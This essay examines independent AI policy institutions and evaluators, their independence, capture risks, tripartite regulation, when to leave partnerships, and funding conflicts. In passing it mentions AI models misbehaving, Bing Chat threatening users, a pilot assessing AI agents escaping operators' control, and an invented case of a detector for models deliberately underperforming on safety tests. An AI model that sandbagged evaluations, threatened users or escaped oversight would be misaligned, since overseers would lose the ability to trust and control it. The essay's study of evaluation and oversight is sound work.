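# Independent policy institutions between AI companies and government

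## What these institutions do and why both sides use them

Independent policy institutions are non-governmental bodies that inform public policy through research, evaluation or convening. The companies they study do not control them. In artificial intelligence (AI), they work between governments and frontier developers (the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models). Some write policy proposals, some test models for dangerous abilities, and some try to get companies, academics and campaigners to agree on common practices. Few existed before 2016.

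These institutions are needed because AI companies have knowledge that governments need in order to use their authority well. A developer knows what went into a model, what its own tests found, how the model misbehaved during training and how closely staff followed the company's safety rules. A government can pass laws and compel disclosure, but it usually learns such things late, and often only when the company decides to share them. The public can try the finished product and read what the company publishes. A company may also propose the terms on which the government receives its information. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had misbehaved in several worrying ways, and a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint reported that the company would itself propose a mechanism for reporting such incidents to the US federal government.

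AI regulators rely on technical expertise that the companies they regulate are often best placed to produce. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of that advantage in the evidence cited by 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and more legal sources. So companies do not appear to get their way by overwhelming officials with citations. But a count of citations misses unpublished test results and internal incident logs, and an outside body with access to these could tell a government something new.

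### What each side gives and gets

An intermediary is a third party that passes information, proposals or assurance between those who make rules and those the rules apply to. A developer that works with one may give it early access to a model, internal documents and researchers' time. In return, the developer chiefly gains credibility. A company's own statement that its model is safe persuades few people who do not already trust the company, and the same finding is more convincing from an outsider with a reputation to lose. The developer may also learn better methods, since a small specialist team can know more than the company's own staff about measuring a particular danger. It may also get some early notice of what officials will want. A less creditable motive is to make a law look unnecessary through a visible partnership with a respected institute.

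Officials listen to these institutions, lend them some standing and occasionally fund them. METR, a research non-profit in California that tests frontier models, lists the British government's AI Security Institute among its funders. In exchange, officials get technical expertise they would struggle to hire and an outside assessment of a company's claims. The public contributes little except trust, and how much it benefits depends on what the institution is free to publish.

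The exchange can give companies something that passes for outside scrutiny without assuring the public that it will hear of a bad result. METR's early work included tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and METR later had to explain that it had not audited either model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* gives the reasons. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, and METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect the decision to release. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

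### The main types

Policy institutes produce analysis and proposals. Examples include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in the United States. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a typical brief from the American institute, compares the bodies that seven jurisdictions had set up to examine advanced AI and lays out the criticisms of them. Researchers doing this kind of work need conversations with developers more than they need access to confidential information.

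Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, a group with roots in London that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, need much more access to a model than an ordinary customer gets. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot, the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside AI developers could escape their operators' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed going further and embedding outside evaluators in the companies.

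The Partnership on AI is a multi-party body founded by large technology companies in 2016. Its members now also include universities, media organisations and civil society groups. Its strength is that people who usually disagree have agreed on its guidance. But needing that agreement makes it hard for such a body to go further than its most reluctant members want.

AI Now, a research institute in New York, studies the power of large technology companies and argues for binding limits on them. It doesn't ask the companies for access, so it lacks the confidential information that an evaluator can obtain, and its researchers have to build their case from what is public or what insiders choose to tell them. But because it has no access to lose, it can question whether a company should be building a product at all. That question is awkward for a group whose next project depends on the company's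 cooperation.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, though it can look like an independent policy institution. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its members are AI developers. It can do sound technical work, such as on common testing methods, and rivals may share information there that they would not share with outsiders. But its members govern it, so its endorsement of their conduct is not independent assurance.

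The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, are government bodies. According to the column in Mint, AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies, while CAISI has $10 million a year. Like private evaluators, these institutes can only request cooperation from companies. Araujo and colleagues describe the British, American and Japanese institutes of 2023 and 2024 as technical bodies with no regulatory powers, and the column says AISI's dealings with developers were still voluntary in September 2026. AISI's staff are also bound by strict non-disclosure agreements. Government institutes are free of commercial conflicts of interest and can get test results to a minister more directly, but they answer to that minister, who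 may also want to attract the same companies. Araujo and colleagues also report the complaint that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, could affect their impartiality.

### Three accounts of the go-between

Scholars studied intermediaries in food safety, finance and pollution control long before anyone tested a language model. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) starts from the usual picture of regulation, in which a regulator (R) makes rules that a target (T) has to follow. It adds an intermediary (I), meaning any actor that works directly or indirectly with the regulator to affect what the target does. The R-I-T chain describes both the private auditors who monitor food imports for the US Food and Drug Administration and the certifiers who inspect producers for Fairtrade. Regulators use intermediaries for capacities they lack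 or could acquire only at greater cost. These are expertise, independence, legitimacy and the practical ability to do the work, including access to the target.

Intermediaries also pass information from companies back to regulators. When a company objects to a rule, an intermediary can filter the objection, make it more useful to the regulator and spare the regulator direct pressure from the company. It can also add something that serves its own interests. Its assurances may also be worthless. Accredited private auditors had certified a factory in Karachi shortly before it caught fire in 2012.

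This model fits AI less well in one respect. Abbott and Levi-Faur deal mainly with what happens after a regulator has adopted a rule, but much of the work on frontier AI has preceded binding rules. Developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and an evaluator may check a company against a standard that the company wrote. The rule-maker and the target are then the same firm. The model allows for such overlaps, as in Responsible Care, a programme in which the chemical industry's association sets rules for its own members. The Frontier Model Forum is close to that case. An association can develop interests distinct from those of any single member, but they remain the industry's interests. An evaluator that checks a company against the company's own framework can establish whether the company followed it, but needs a separate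 standard to judge whether the framework is adequate.

David Guston's idea of the boundary organisation concerns knowledge more than rules. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) builds on research in the sociology of science which holds that no essential method separates science from everything else, and that people draw the line according to circumstances and strategy. Blurring the line between science and politics can lead to more productive policy, but it can also politicise the science or make political choices look technical. A boundary organisation is meant to keep exchanges between the two stable. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets three criteria for one: it creates opportunities to make and use shared products, such as a computer model or a report, that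 each side can use for its own purposes; it involves people from both sides and professionals who mediate; and it has a distinct line of accountability to each side.

Of the cases in that report, the Health Effects Institute comes closest to the situation in AI. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry were fighting over emissions standards and the science behind them. In 1977 Congress required the industry to prove that its products did not threaten public health, but the EPA did not trust the industry to provide that proof. To resolve this, the EPA and the car makers jointly funded the institute, each paying about $3 million of its $6 million yearly budget. The sponsors approved appointments to the board, chaired by Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, but the board then acted independently. One committee chose and oversaw the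 research. A separate committee reviewed the results, and the institute published that committee's critique together with the investigators' report.

The arrangement produced good science but not always useful science, which is a risk when researchers are too distant from the people who need the answers. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute in 1993, it praised the quality of the research but found it lacking in relevance and timeliness. The Academy recommended, among other things, that the institute improve its relationship with its sponsors and seek sponsors outside the car industry.

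Applying the idea to AI calls for caution, because Guston and colleagues called their workshop a plausibility probe and did not formally test whether boundary organisations improve policy. More seriously, Guston's scheme makes these organisations accountable to politics and science, and if a company takes the place of science, the institute is held to that company's interests instead of to standards of evidence. At the Health Effects Institute, industry was a sponsor, and the board stood between the sponsors and the findings.

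Roger Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes the roles experts can take with decision makers, restated from his book *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate tries to reduce the decision maker's choices, often to one. An honest broker makes "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", a phrase from the book quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which tells people where they could go and leaves the decision to them. He also describes a science arbiter, who answers factual questions, and a pure scientist, who stays out of policy and may not exist.

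METR acts as a science arbiter when it measures whether a model can carry out a given task. AI Now is openly an issue advocate, a role Pielke considers fundamental to a healthy democracy. A policy institute may change roles from one paper to the next. It acts as a broker when it sets out five ways of licensing developers and the likely cost of each, and as an advocate when it recommends one of them. Pielke warns against the stealth issue advocate, who hides a preference behind a claim to be reporting the science. An institute that cooperates with companies can do something similar less visibly, by leaving out the options its partners dislike and so narrowing the choice without openly advocating anything.

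Not everyone accepts that anyone can be an honest broker. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who accepts that all analysis serves some constituency and still tries to help people solve problems together. Pielke concedes that a single expert can rarely be an honest broker on a heated subject, and thinks committees do it best. Lindblom's standard looks more realistic for AI institutes, since many of their staff took the job because they already held strong views about the dangers of AI. They can declare those views and still present the alternatives fairly.

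### Independence and capture

Independence is at least three qualities, though people often speak of it as one. An institution is financially independent when no one with a stake in its findings could cripple it by withdrawing money. It is organisationally independent when it controls its own board, hiring, agenda and publications. It is intellectually independent when its staff use their judgement to pick the questions that matter and follow the evidence, even to conclusions that their funders, friends and former employers will dislike.

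METR's early pilots show that an institution can have one kind of independence without another. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it has never accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations, and METR also refuses donations from those companies' employees. But it had signed away part of its organisational independence, and could not disclose what it found about GPT-4 and Claude. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, got half its money from the industry it studied, but its board ran its own affairs.

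An institute that takes no company money can still depend on other funders. Epoch AI's *Our funding*, the donor list of a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, shows a single grant of about $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. A foundation does not sell AI models, but an institute that relies heavily on its grants will hesitate to contradict it.

Intellectual independence is the hardest of the three to write into a contract or inspect from outside. Barnes explains that METR has to judge increasingly complex safety arguments, so it must hire people who might otherwise work at the companies. The background that qualifies these people may also lead them to share the companies' assumptions about which risks matter and what pace of development is normal. The column in Mint mentions "questions about its independence" without saying what they are or which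 kind of independence is in doubt.

Capture occurs when a public or public-interest body is steered away from its founding purpose and towards a private interest. It can happen to an intermediary as easily as to a regulator, through money, shared staff or control of the facts used to make decisions (information capture), even if nobody involved is acting in bad faith.

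## Deciding whether to work with a company, and when to stop

An institution that keeps away from companies is harder to capture, but it also learns less about them. Most institutions can choose among several degrees of closeness, and they can work more closely with one company than with another.

### Five degrees of closeness

Outside criticism is the most distant relationship a policy institution can have with a company. Critics know only what is public, what insiders leak and what anyone can learn by using the product, but they can publish anything libel law allows. The main risk is that they get something wrong. A company can embarrass a critic by citing one unpublished test result, and the critic can't check whether the company selected it from many others.

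In informal dialogue, researchers talk to company staff without a contract, usually after promising not to quote them. They learn which proposals the staff consider unworkable, and why. They remain free to publish their own views but can't easily cite what they heard. The risk is that they gradually start softening their drafts because they expect to keep meeting the people they write about.

Convening means bringing companies and their critics together to agree on something. The convener learns what each company will concede, and can publish whatever the group accepts. But it will hesitate to criticize a member publicly while the talks continue, and it may end up putting its name on a text that took two years to write and changes nothing.

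An institution learns most about a model's dangers when the company gives it access, because its staff can test the model before release and may see internal documents. The contract determines what they can say afterwards. At worst, they learn of a danger and can't warn anyone, while the public is reassured to hear that outsiders tested the model. METR faced both risks in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude.

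Paid service is the closest way of working with a company. The institution acts as a consultant, learns what it needs for the job and usually hands over a report that the client owns. It can say little without the client's consent, and it may come to depend on further contracts. Some institutions refuse company money for this reason.

An institution can also take a useful position between working with a company and staying away. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations did not have the resources to fill every seat it was offered on committees that wrote product standards. It sat on about 50 at a time. Sometimes it declined a seat for the time being but asked for the drafts and minutes, so that it could step in later. The standards body had good reason to warn the federation about anything that affected consumers, since the federation would probably find out anyway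 and cause trouble. This account comes from *Tripartism* (1991), by Ayres and Braithwaite, one of whom was at the federation at the time.

### Tripartism: adding a third party to the bargain

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, ask how a regulator could cooperate with a company without ending up on the company's side. They start from a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz, in which an agency regulates a firm's sulphur pollution. The game's figures are annual.

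| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency insists on the letter of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, at a cost to the firm of $2 million | 125 tons removed, at a cost of $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, at a cost of $1 million | 75 tons removed, at a cost of $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict whether or not the firm evades. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, which puts them in the bottom right-hand corner, although cooperation would give cleaner air for less money. But if they expect to meet repeatedly, each can start by cooperating and punish the other for defecting, and cooperation can then last.

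The conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate also make capture easier. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's study of 96 Australian regulators linked a cooperative style to four of these conditions: few companies to regulate, a single industry, regular contact between companies and the same inspectors, and a high share of inspectors who had worked in the industry. The usual protections against capture, such as rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, break up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

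Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as a matter of degree. In their model, an agency gives the firm's interests a weight of α and its own public aims a weight of 1 − α, where α runs from 0 (no capture) to 1 (complete capture). Suppose that being strict with an evading firm removes 25 tons of sulphur, which is worth $1 million to the public, and costs the firm an extra $2 million. The agency will stop punishing evasion when 2α is greater than 1 − α, which means when α is above one third.

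Some sympathy for the firm is useful because it stops the agency from making pointless demands when the firm is already cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture, and they want to keep it. But on these figures, once the agency's sympathy reaches one third, it becomes both reasonable towards a cooperative firm and lenient towards a cheating one. A firm that knows this will cheat, since cheating costs it $1 million and cooperating costs $2 million.

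Tripartism gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. If the regulator strikes a bad bargain, the group can see it and act. A firm that wants lenient treatment must then win over the regulator and every such group, because any one of them can bring a case, and some campaigners will refuse whatever it offers. With four groups, each as hard to win over as the regulator, the firm must spend five times as much for leniency that is worth no more than before.

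The third party can be captured too, and so can a fourth party added to watch it. Ayres and Braithwaite would make the third party's position contestable. Its members should be able to see what it does in their name, so that they can replace its leaders, and rival groups should be able to take its place. These challenges can be rare as long as the leaders know that one could come.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that excluding campaigners makes them more hostile, in reply to the common worry that including them would wreck sensible compromises. A group that can't tell whether a firm is complying does best to always assume the worst. With good information, it can save its attacks for firms that deserve them. Ayres and Braithwaite describe this case as purely theoretical. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their wider work, argues that they underrate the subtle ways in which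 interest groups get what they want, so their remedies are unlikely to serve the general welfare.

### How much of this holds for AI

A handful of frontier developers deal repeatedly with a handful of evaluators and government institutes, and people move between them. All four conditions in the Australian study are present, so cooperation and capture should both develop easily.

The assumption that independent groups and the government have equal information is mostly wrong. A third-party evaluator may know more than the government about a particular model, but if it has signed a confidentiality agreement, it can't use that knowledge to expose a bad bargain. Campaigners usually know less than either. AI institutes also have no general right to enforce safety rules against a developer in court, so they can penalize it only through publicity or by ending their work with it.

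Contestability, the threat of being replaced by a rival, is a weaker safeguard than it looks because in voluntary AI testing the company chooses its evaluator. Ayres and Braithwaite expected the state, or a council of public interest groups, to choose who took part. Anyone can start an AI policy institute, and journalists and rival researchers are quick to accuse one of being too close to industry, but an evaluator is in little danger of losing its place for becoming too soft and may well lose it for becoming too tough.

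*Empowering Stakeholders*, a law article on collaborative regulation, gives another reason for caution. Its conditions for stable collaboration include that the issues are local and that the interest groups are willing to cooperate. Frontier AI is not a local issue, and some of the groups concerned want the companies to stop what they are doing.

In AI, then, the outsiders with the best information are seldom the ones most free to use it. An evaluator can partly make up for this by publishing enough detail for an uninvolved critic to check its conclusions. The critic can then do some of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted from the third party.

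### Five conditions for constructive engagement

For cooperation to work, both sides must want some of the same things. In Scholz's game, cooperation benefits both sides because the firm can find a way to cut pollution that costs less and leaves the air cleaner. Similarly, an AI developer that is unsure whether its model could help someone build a weapon has its own reasons for wanting an accurate test.

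The company must also need something from the institution, such as a rare skill or a name that officials trust. If other groups would provide the same endorsement on easier terms, the company can go to one of them, and the institution has no bargaining power.

Freedom to publish matters because exposure is the main penalty an institution can impose. Outside pressure matters because a company can put up with a disappointed partner if nobody else cares. Ayres and Braithwaite would let private groups take on some regulatory tasks, but only if the government is ready to step in when they fail. Finally, the institution must be able to afford to leave. If leaving would mean laying off half its staff, the company knows the institution will stay.

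The Health Effects Institute met most of these conditions. The car makers were under orders from Congress and needed evidence that a suspicious EPA would accept, and the institute published its results. But the institute would have struggled without the industry's half of its budget. The EPA paid the other half, which made this dependence less dangerous, so a second sponsor with opposed interests may partly make up for the difficulty of leaving the first.

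In its early pilots, METR took no payment, was free to leave and had skills the companies wanted, but it had no right to publish. It gained experience from the pilots, but the public learned very little about the models. An institution might still accept such terms for a first project to learn the work, provided it says openly that the project gives no assurance about the company's safety.

The two cases suggest that an institution with clean finances still needs the freedom to publish, but they can't prove that these five conditions are the right ones.

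### Which issues are shared and which are contested

Developers, policy institutions and governments all have reason to treat evaluation methods, security and incident reporting as safety priorities. Their interests differ much more on liability (who pays when an AI system causes harm), federal pre-emption (a national law that overrides state laws) and the pace of development.

| Issue | Where interests overlap | Where they part |
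|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Nobody gains from tests that miss dangers or raise false alarms | A bad result may delay a profitable release |
| Security | Neither the company nor its government wants thieves to copy a model | Strong protection is expensive and slows research |
| Incident reporting | Every company can learn from its rivals' failures | No company likes to publicise its own |
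| Liability | Clear rules make it easier to plan and buy insurance | The company pays the compensation |
| Federal pre-emption | One rule is simpler to follow than fifty | A weak national law could cancel stronger state ones |
| Pace of development | Rivals may all prefer a slower race | A company that slows down alone loses ground |

To decide whether to work with a company on a new issue, an institution can ask what the company would lose if the institution got everything it wanted. If the company would lose only some staff time and suffer a little embarrassment, working together is reasonable. If it would lose a large part of its revenue or its freedom to build what it likes, the institution should write its position alone and publish it without asking for the company's agreement.

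A company and a policy institution that agree on an issue in general can still disagree about specific cases. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, although one would have helped other researchers a great deal. Microsoft could favour incident reporting in general and still have had good commercial reasons not to report on that incident.

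A subtler danger is that work on shared issues leaves little time for anything else. Companies will gladly hold workshop after workshop with an institution on evaluation methods, and after three years it may have published nothing on liability, even though no company asked it to stay silent. It can guard against this by reserving some staff and money each year for questions its partners would rather it didn't discuss.

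### The case for distance

AI Now wants binding limits on the large technology companies. Working with them could waste its time, and even a successful partnership may help them avoid those limits. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge (2025) showing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. An evaluator could contribute to this even if everything it published were true. After it runs a careful test, the company could tell legislators that experts already check its models, and the legislators might then move on to other issues.

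Casper and colleagues make a related argument against waiting for more evidence before acting, because companies control much of the relevant information and have little reason to release it. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said that AI policy had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, partly because they saw little evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades arguing that more research was needed before anyone acted. An institution that produces evidence with the companies' help can give a government the same excuse to delay, because the government can always wait for the next report.

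Casper and colleagues also found conflicts of interest among people who ask for more evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen authors, argued that far-reaching AI policies should meet a high standard of evidence. The article did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit AI companies. One was a vice-president at Meta and the others had co-founded companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. These ties don't make the article wrong, but a legislator would have wanted to know about them.

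The comparison with tobacco is suggestive but limited. By the 1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the industry was disputing a harm that had already happened. Many of the gravest claims about AI concern harms that have not happened, so an honest person can be unsure about them. The argument about who holds the evidence still applies, because if only the companies can find out whether a danger is real, their word that nobody has found one is weak evidence that none exists.

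### The case for engaging

People who work with companies argue that companies make many of the important decisions, and that outsiders should be present when they do. *On Independence and Influence* (2019), a statement by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes this case confidently. John Etchemendy, the institute's co-director, wrote that technology companies would most directly drive AI's effects on people, so it was essential to represent their view fairly alongside their critics'. The institute sought money from five kinds of source, two of them corporate, so as not to depend on any one. It also claimed complete intellectual and operational independence. That claim is hard to check from outside, and having a wide range of funders protects an institute less if many of them have the same interests.

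Terah Lyons made a more modest case when she ran the Partnership on AI. In VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*, she described trying to push companies to behave in ways that did not come naturally to them, while helping campaigners and academics deal with those companies. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, argued from two decades of talking to companies that where governments can't or won't regulate, bodies that bring companies and critics together should provide both principles and independent assessments.

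Officials also want facts that outsiders may not have. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An evaluator with access to a frontier model can supply both. Critics can cite research and law, but few can report how an unreleased model behaved.

The two camps disagree less about the value of evidence than about whether rules or evidence should come first. Casper and colleagues want governments to pass rules that bring evidence to light, and to do so before anyone has proved the worst dangers. Evaluators can support that and keep testing models in the meantime. The critics have a point, though, about any institution that doesn't publicly support laws giving every qualified evaluator the access that companies now grant it as a favour.

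Groups that keep their distance from a company and groups that work with it can also help each other. In 2020 Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to police for a year. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, an analyst at Access Now, a digital rights group, attributed this to years of pressure from civil society groups, investors and other advocates. Campaigners have an interest in claiming such victories, and IBM had announced its withdrawal from the business two days earlier. Even so, a company will be more willing to make a small change that an adviser requests when others are demanding a large one.

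### Leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, or by staying and complaining. The possibility of leaving gives their complaints some force. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most about standards may go first, and the remaining members will complain less. A company might therefore welcome its strictest critic's resignation from a joint body.

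Access Now tried to change the Partnership on AI from within before resigning. When it joined, it said that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. As a member, it commented on the Partnership's paper about facial recognition and asked for red lines, meaning uses that nobody should develop. The Partnership published an educational guide but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*.

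Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020, after about a year. In its letter, Access Now said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also accepted that the Partnership's publications could never match its position, because Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that enable mass surveillance. More governments were becoming open to such bans, so Access Now expected to achieve more elsewhere.

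The resignation had no clear effect on the Partnership or its members. The Amazon decision came a few months before it. Access Now gained time and ended its association with papers that fell short of its demands. Of the five conditions, an overlap of interest was the most plainly missing. An organisation that wants to ban a product has little to negotiate with the companies that sell it, and Access Now might have seen this before it joined.

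The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital rights group, had been much more deeply involved in the body it left, the Global Network Initiative. EFF helped to found the initiative in 2008, after Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about a journalist, Shi Tao, who then went to prison. The initiative brought internet companies together with human rights groups, investors and academics, and arranged independent assessments of how the companies handled government demands for censorship and user data. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how far the agency's surveillance reached into those companies' services.

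EFF (2013) wrote in its resignation letter that secret government orders prevented the companies from telling fellow members what was happening, and that no audit, however independent, would uncover the damage. It could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what the companies told it about their security. EFF did not accuse the companies of bad faith. It credited the initiative with real progress, supported the groups that stayed and remained open to working with them. EFF said in its press release that it would keep advising the initiative and talking to companies from outside. On the scale of closeness, it had moved from convening back to informal dialogue and criticism.

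Later events partly supported its doubts. Within about three weeks of the resignation, six technology companies wrote to US Senate leaders asking for more transparency and for reform of government surveillance. Four of the six were members of the Global Network Initiative, according to its *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013). Nothing links the letter to EFF's resignation, and the Snowden revelations are enough to explain it.

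The first full assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo appeared in January 2014. The assessors found that the companies had policies and procedures to carry out the Global Network Initiative's standards. But Human Rights Watch (2014) pointed out that the assessors could not examine national security requests in the United States. The initiative also admitted in its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) that legal privilege claims had limited what the assessors could see.

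More than two years after EFF left the initiative, the Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University resigned as well. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, its directors, Labowitz and Posner (2016), asked for a credible and transparent system for judging whether companies complied with human rights standards. They thought the board and members had too little interest in dealing with such questions.

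There is little evidence that these resignations reformed the organisation, but leaving does immediately stop an institution from vouching for something it can't verify. EFF's case also shows a gap in the five conditions, which cover what an institution may publish but not what the company may tell it. An AI evaluator with full publication rights could still be misled if a developer does secret work for a government. Before starting, the evaluator should ask whether any law or contract forbids the company's staff from answering its questions, and it should publish the reply.

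An institution can more easily recognise when to leave if it has set the conditions in advance. Its board might decide to withdraw if the company blocks a finding, refuses to correct a false account of the institution's work, or goes a year without changing its conduct in any way the staff can name. The board should write these conditions down before the project begins, when nobody has yet made friends through it or hired people for it. It should also decide whether the institution may publicly explain why it left. Access Now and EFF both published their letters, so other groups could judge for themselves whether to stay.

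### Two invitations

Both of these invitations are invented. In the first, a frontier developer has built a method for detecting when a model deliberately does badly on safety tests. It asks an evaluator with twelve staff to try to break the method. Two people would spend eight weeks on it, with access to the model and the company's results. The company offers no payment. The evaluator may publish whatever it concludes after the company has had 30 days to ask for the removal of specific trade secrets.

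The evaluator should accept the company's offer. The company gains nothing from a detector that doesn't work, and it can't show that its detector is reliable without help from people who are trying to fool it. A government institute plans to test the same model in the spring, so readers could soon compare a flattering report with the institute's. The evaluator has eighteen months of foundation money and could abandon the project without laying anyone off.

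The weak point is that the company may announce that independent experts have found its model safe. So the evaluator also asks that its report open with a list of what it did not test, and that the company correct any public statement that goes beyond the report's findings. If the company won't agree to make corrections, the evaluator should turn the project down after all.

The other invitation pays more. A developer is forming an expert council on a bill in Congress that would create a national system for reporting AI incidents and override state AI laws. It offers a policy institute a seat and $400,000 a year, about a quarter of the institute's budget. The meetings are confidential. The council will issue a joint statement before a Senate hearing, and members agree not to criticise it publicly for twelve months.

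The company and the institute both prioritise incident reporting, and the institute has good ideas about it. But the company has tied it to pre-emption, so a statement in favour of the bill supports both. The company has enough lawyers to draft a reporting rule, so it mainly needs the institute for its reputation. The hearing puts outside pressure on the company, and the council exists to relieve that pressure. By the second year, the institute would have spent the money on staff and would find it painful to leave.

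The institute should refuse, but it can keep talking to the company. It can ask for the drafts, as the Australian consumer federation did, send the company and the Senate the same published comments on incident reporting, and set out its view of pre-emption in a separate paper. If the company then offers an unpaid seat with no limits on dissent, the institute could reasonably attend the meetings on incident reporting, but it should keep its name off any statement about the whole bill.

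## Paying for the work without giving the payer control

An institute that refuses $400,000 from a developer still has to pay salaries, and nearly every potential funder has some interest in what it publishes. Funders rarely ask for a false result, but they may fund one question and not another, or ask for gentler wording in a draft. Often they influence the work without doing anything, because staff who hope for another grant withhold awkward findings.

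METR's funding has risen quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, CNBC (2026) reported. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because donors may spread commitments over several years. In September, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it did not settle who would pay the evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described "a lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

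### What sponsorship does to findings

Most of the evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) drew on 75 papers to compare drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95 per cent CI 1.19 to 1.37) and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34, 95 per cent CI 1.19 to 1.51).

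The sponsored studies looked about as sound as the others on the usual checks, and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so poor method did not explain the gap. A manufacturer can get a good result without cheating by testing its drug against a weak rival or at a dose that favors it. Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, and comparing sponsored studies with others can't separate these two explanations.

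An AI developer can similarly decide which version of a model outsiders test, which dangers they look for and how many days they get. Even a careful evaluator working within those limits may make the model look safer than it is.

Policy institutes mostly interpret research that others have done, so an older study of review articles is more relevant to them. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the same scientific question. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After adjusting for each review's quality, date, topic and peer-review status, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval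 of 16 to 477, but even the lower bound is very large.

The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind. The industry may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. Either way, a legislator reading the reviews saw more of one opinion because of the industry's money. An AI company could have the same effect without influencing any author, by funding sympathetic policy institutes so that they grow.

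### Fees, grants and company foundations

A developer that pays for an evaluation usually has a say in which topics it covers. The fee also gives the evaluator a reason to please the developer, in order to win the next contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls a related case, in which Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

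Some evaluators charge developers anyway. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price because it believes a healthy field has to pay its evaluators. It refuses payment that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit, argues for charging because its donors would be subsidising a rich company if it tested that company's model for free.

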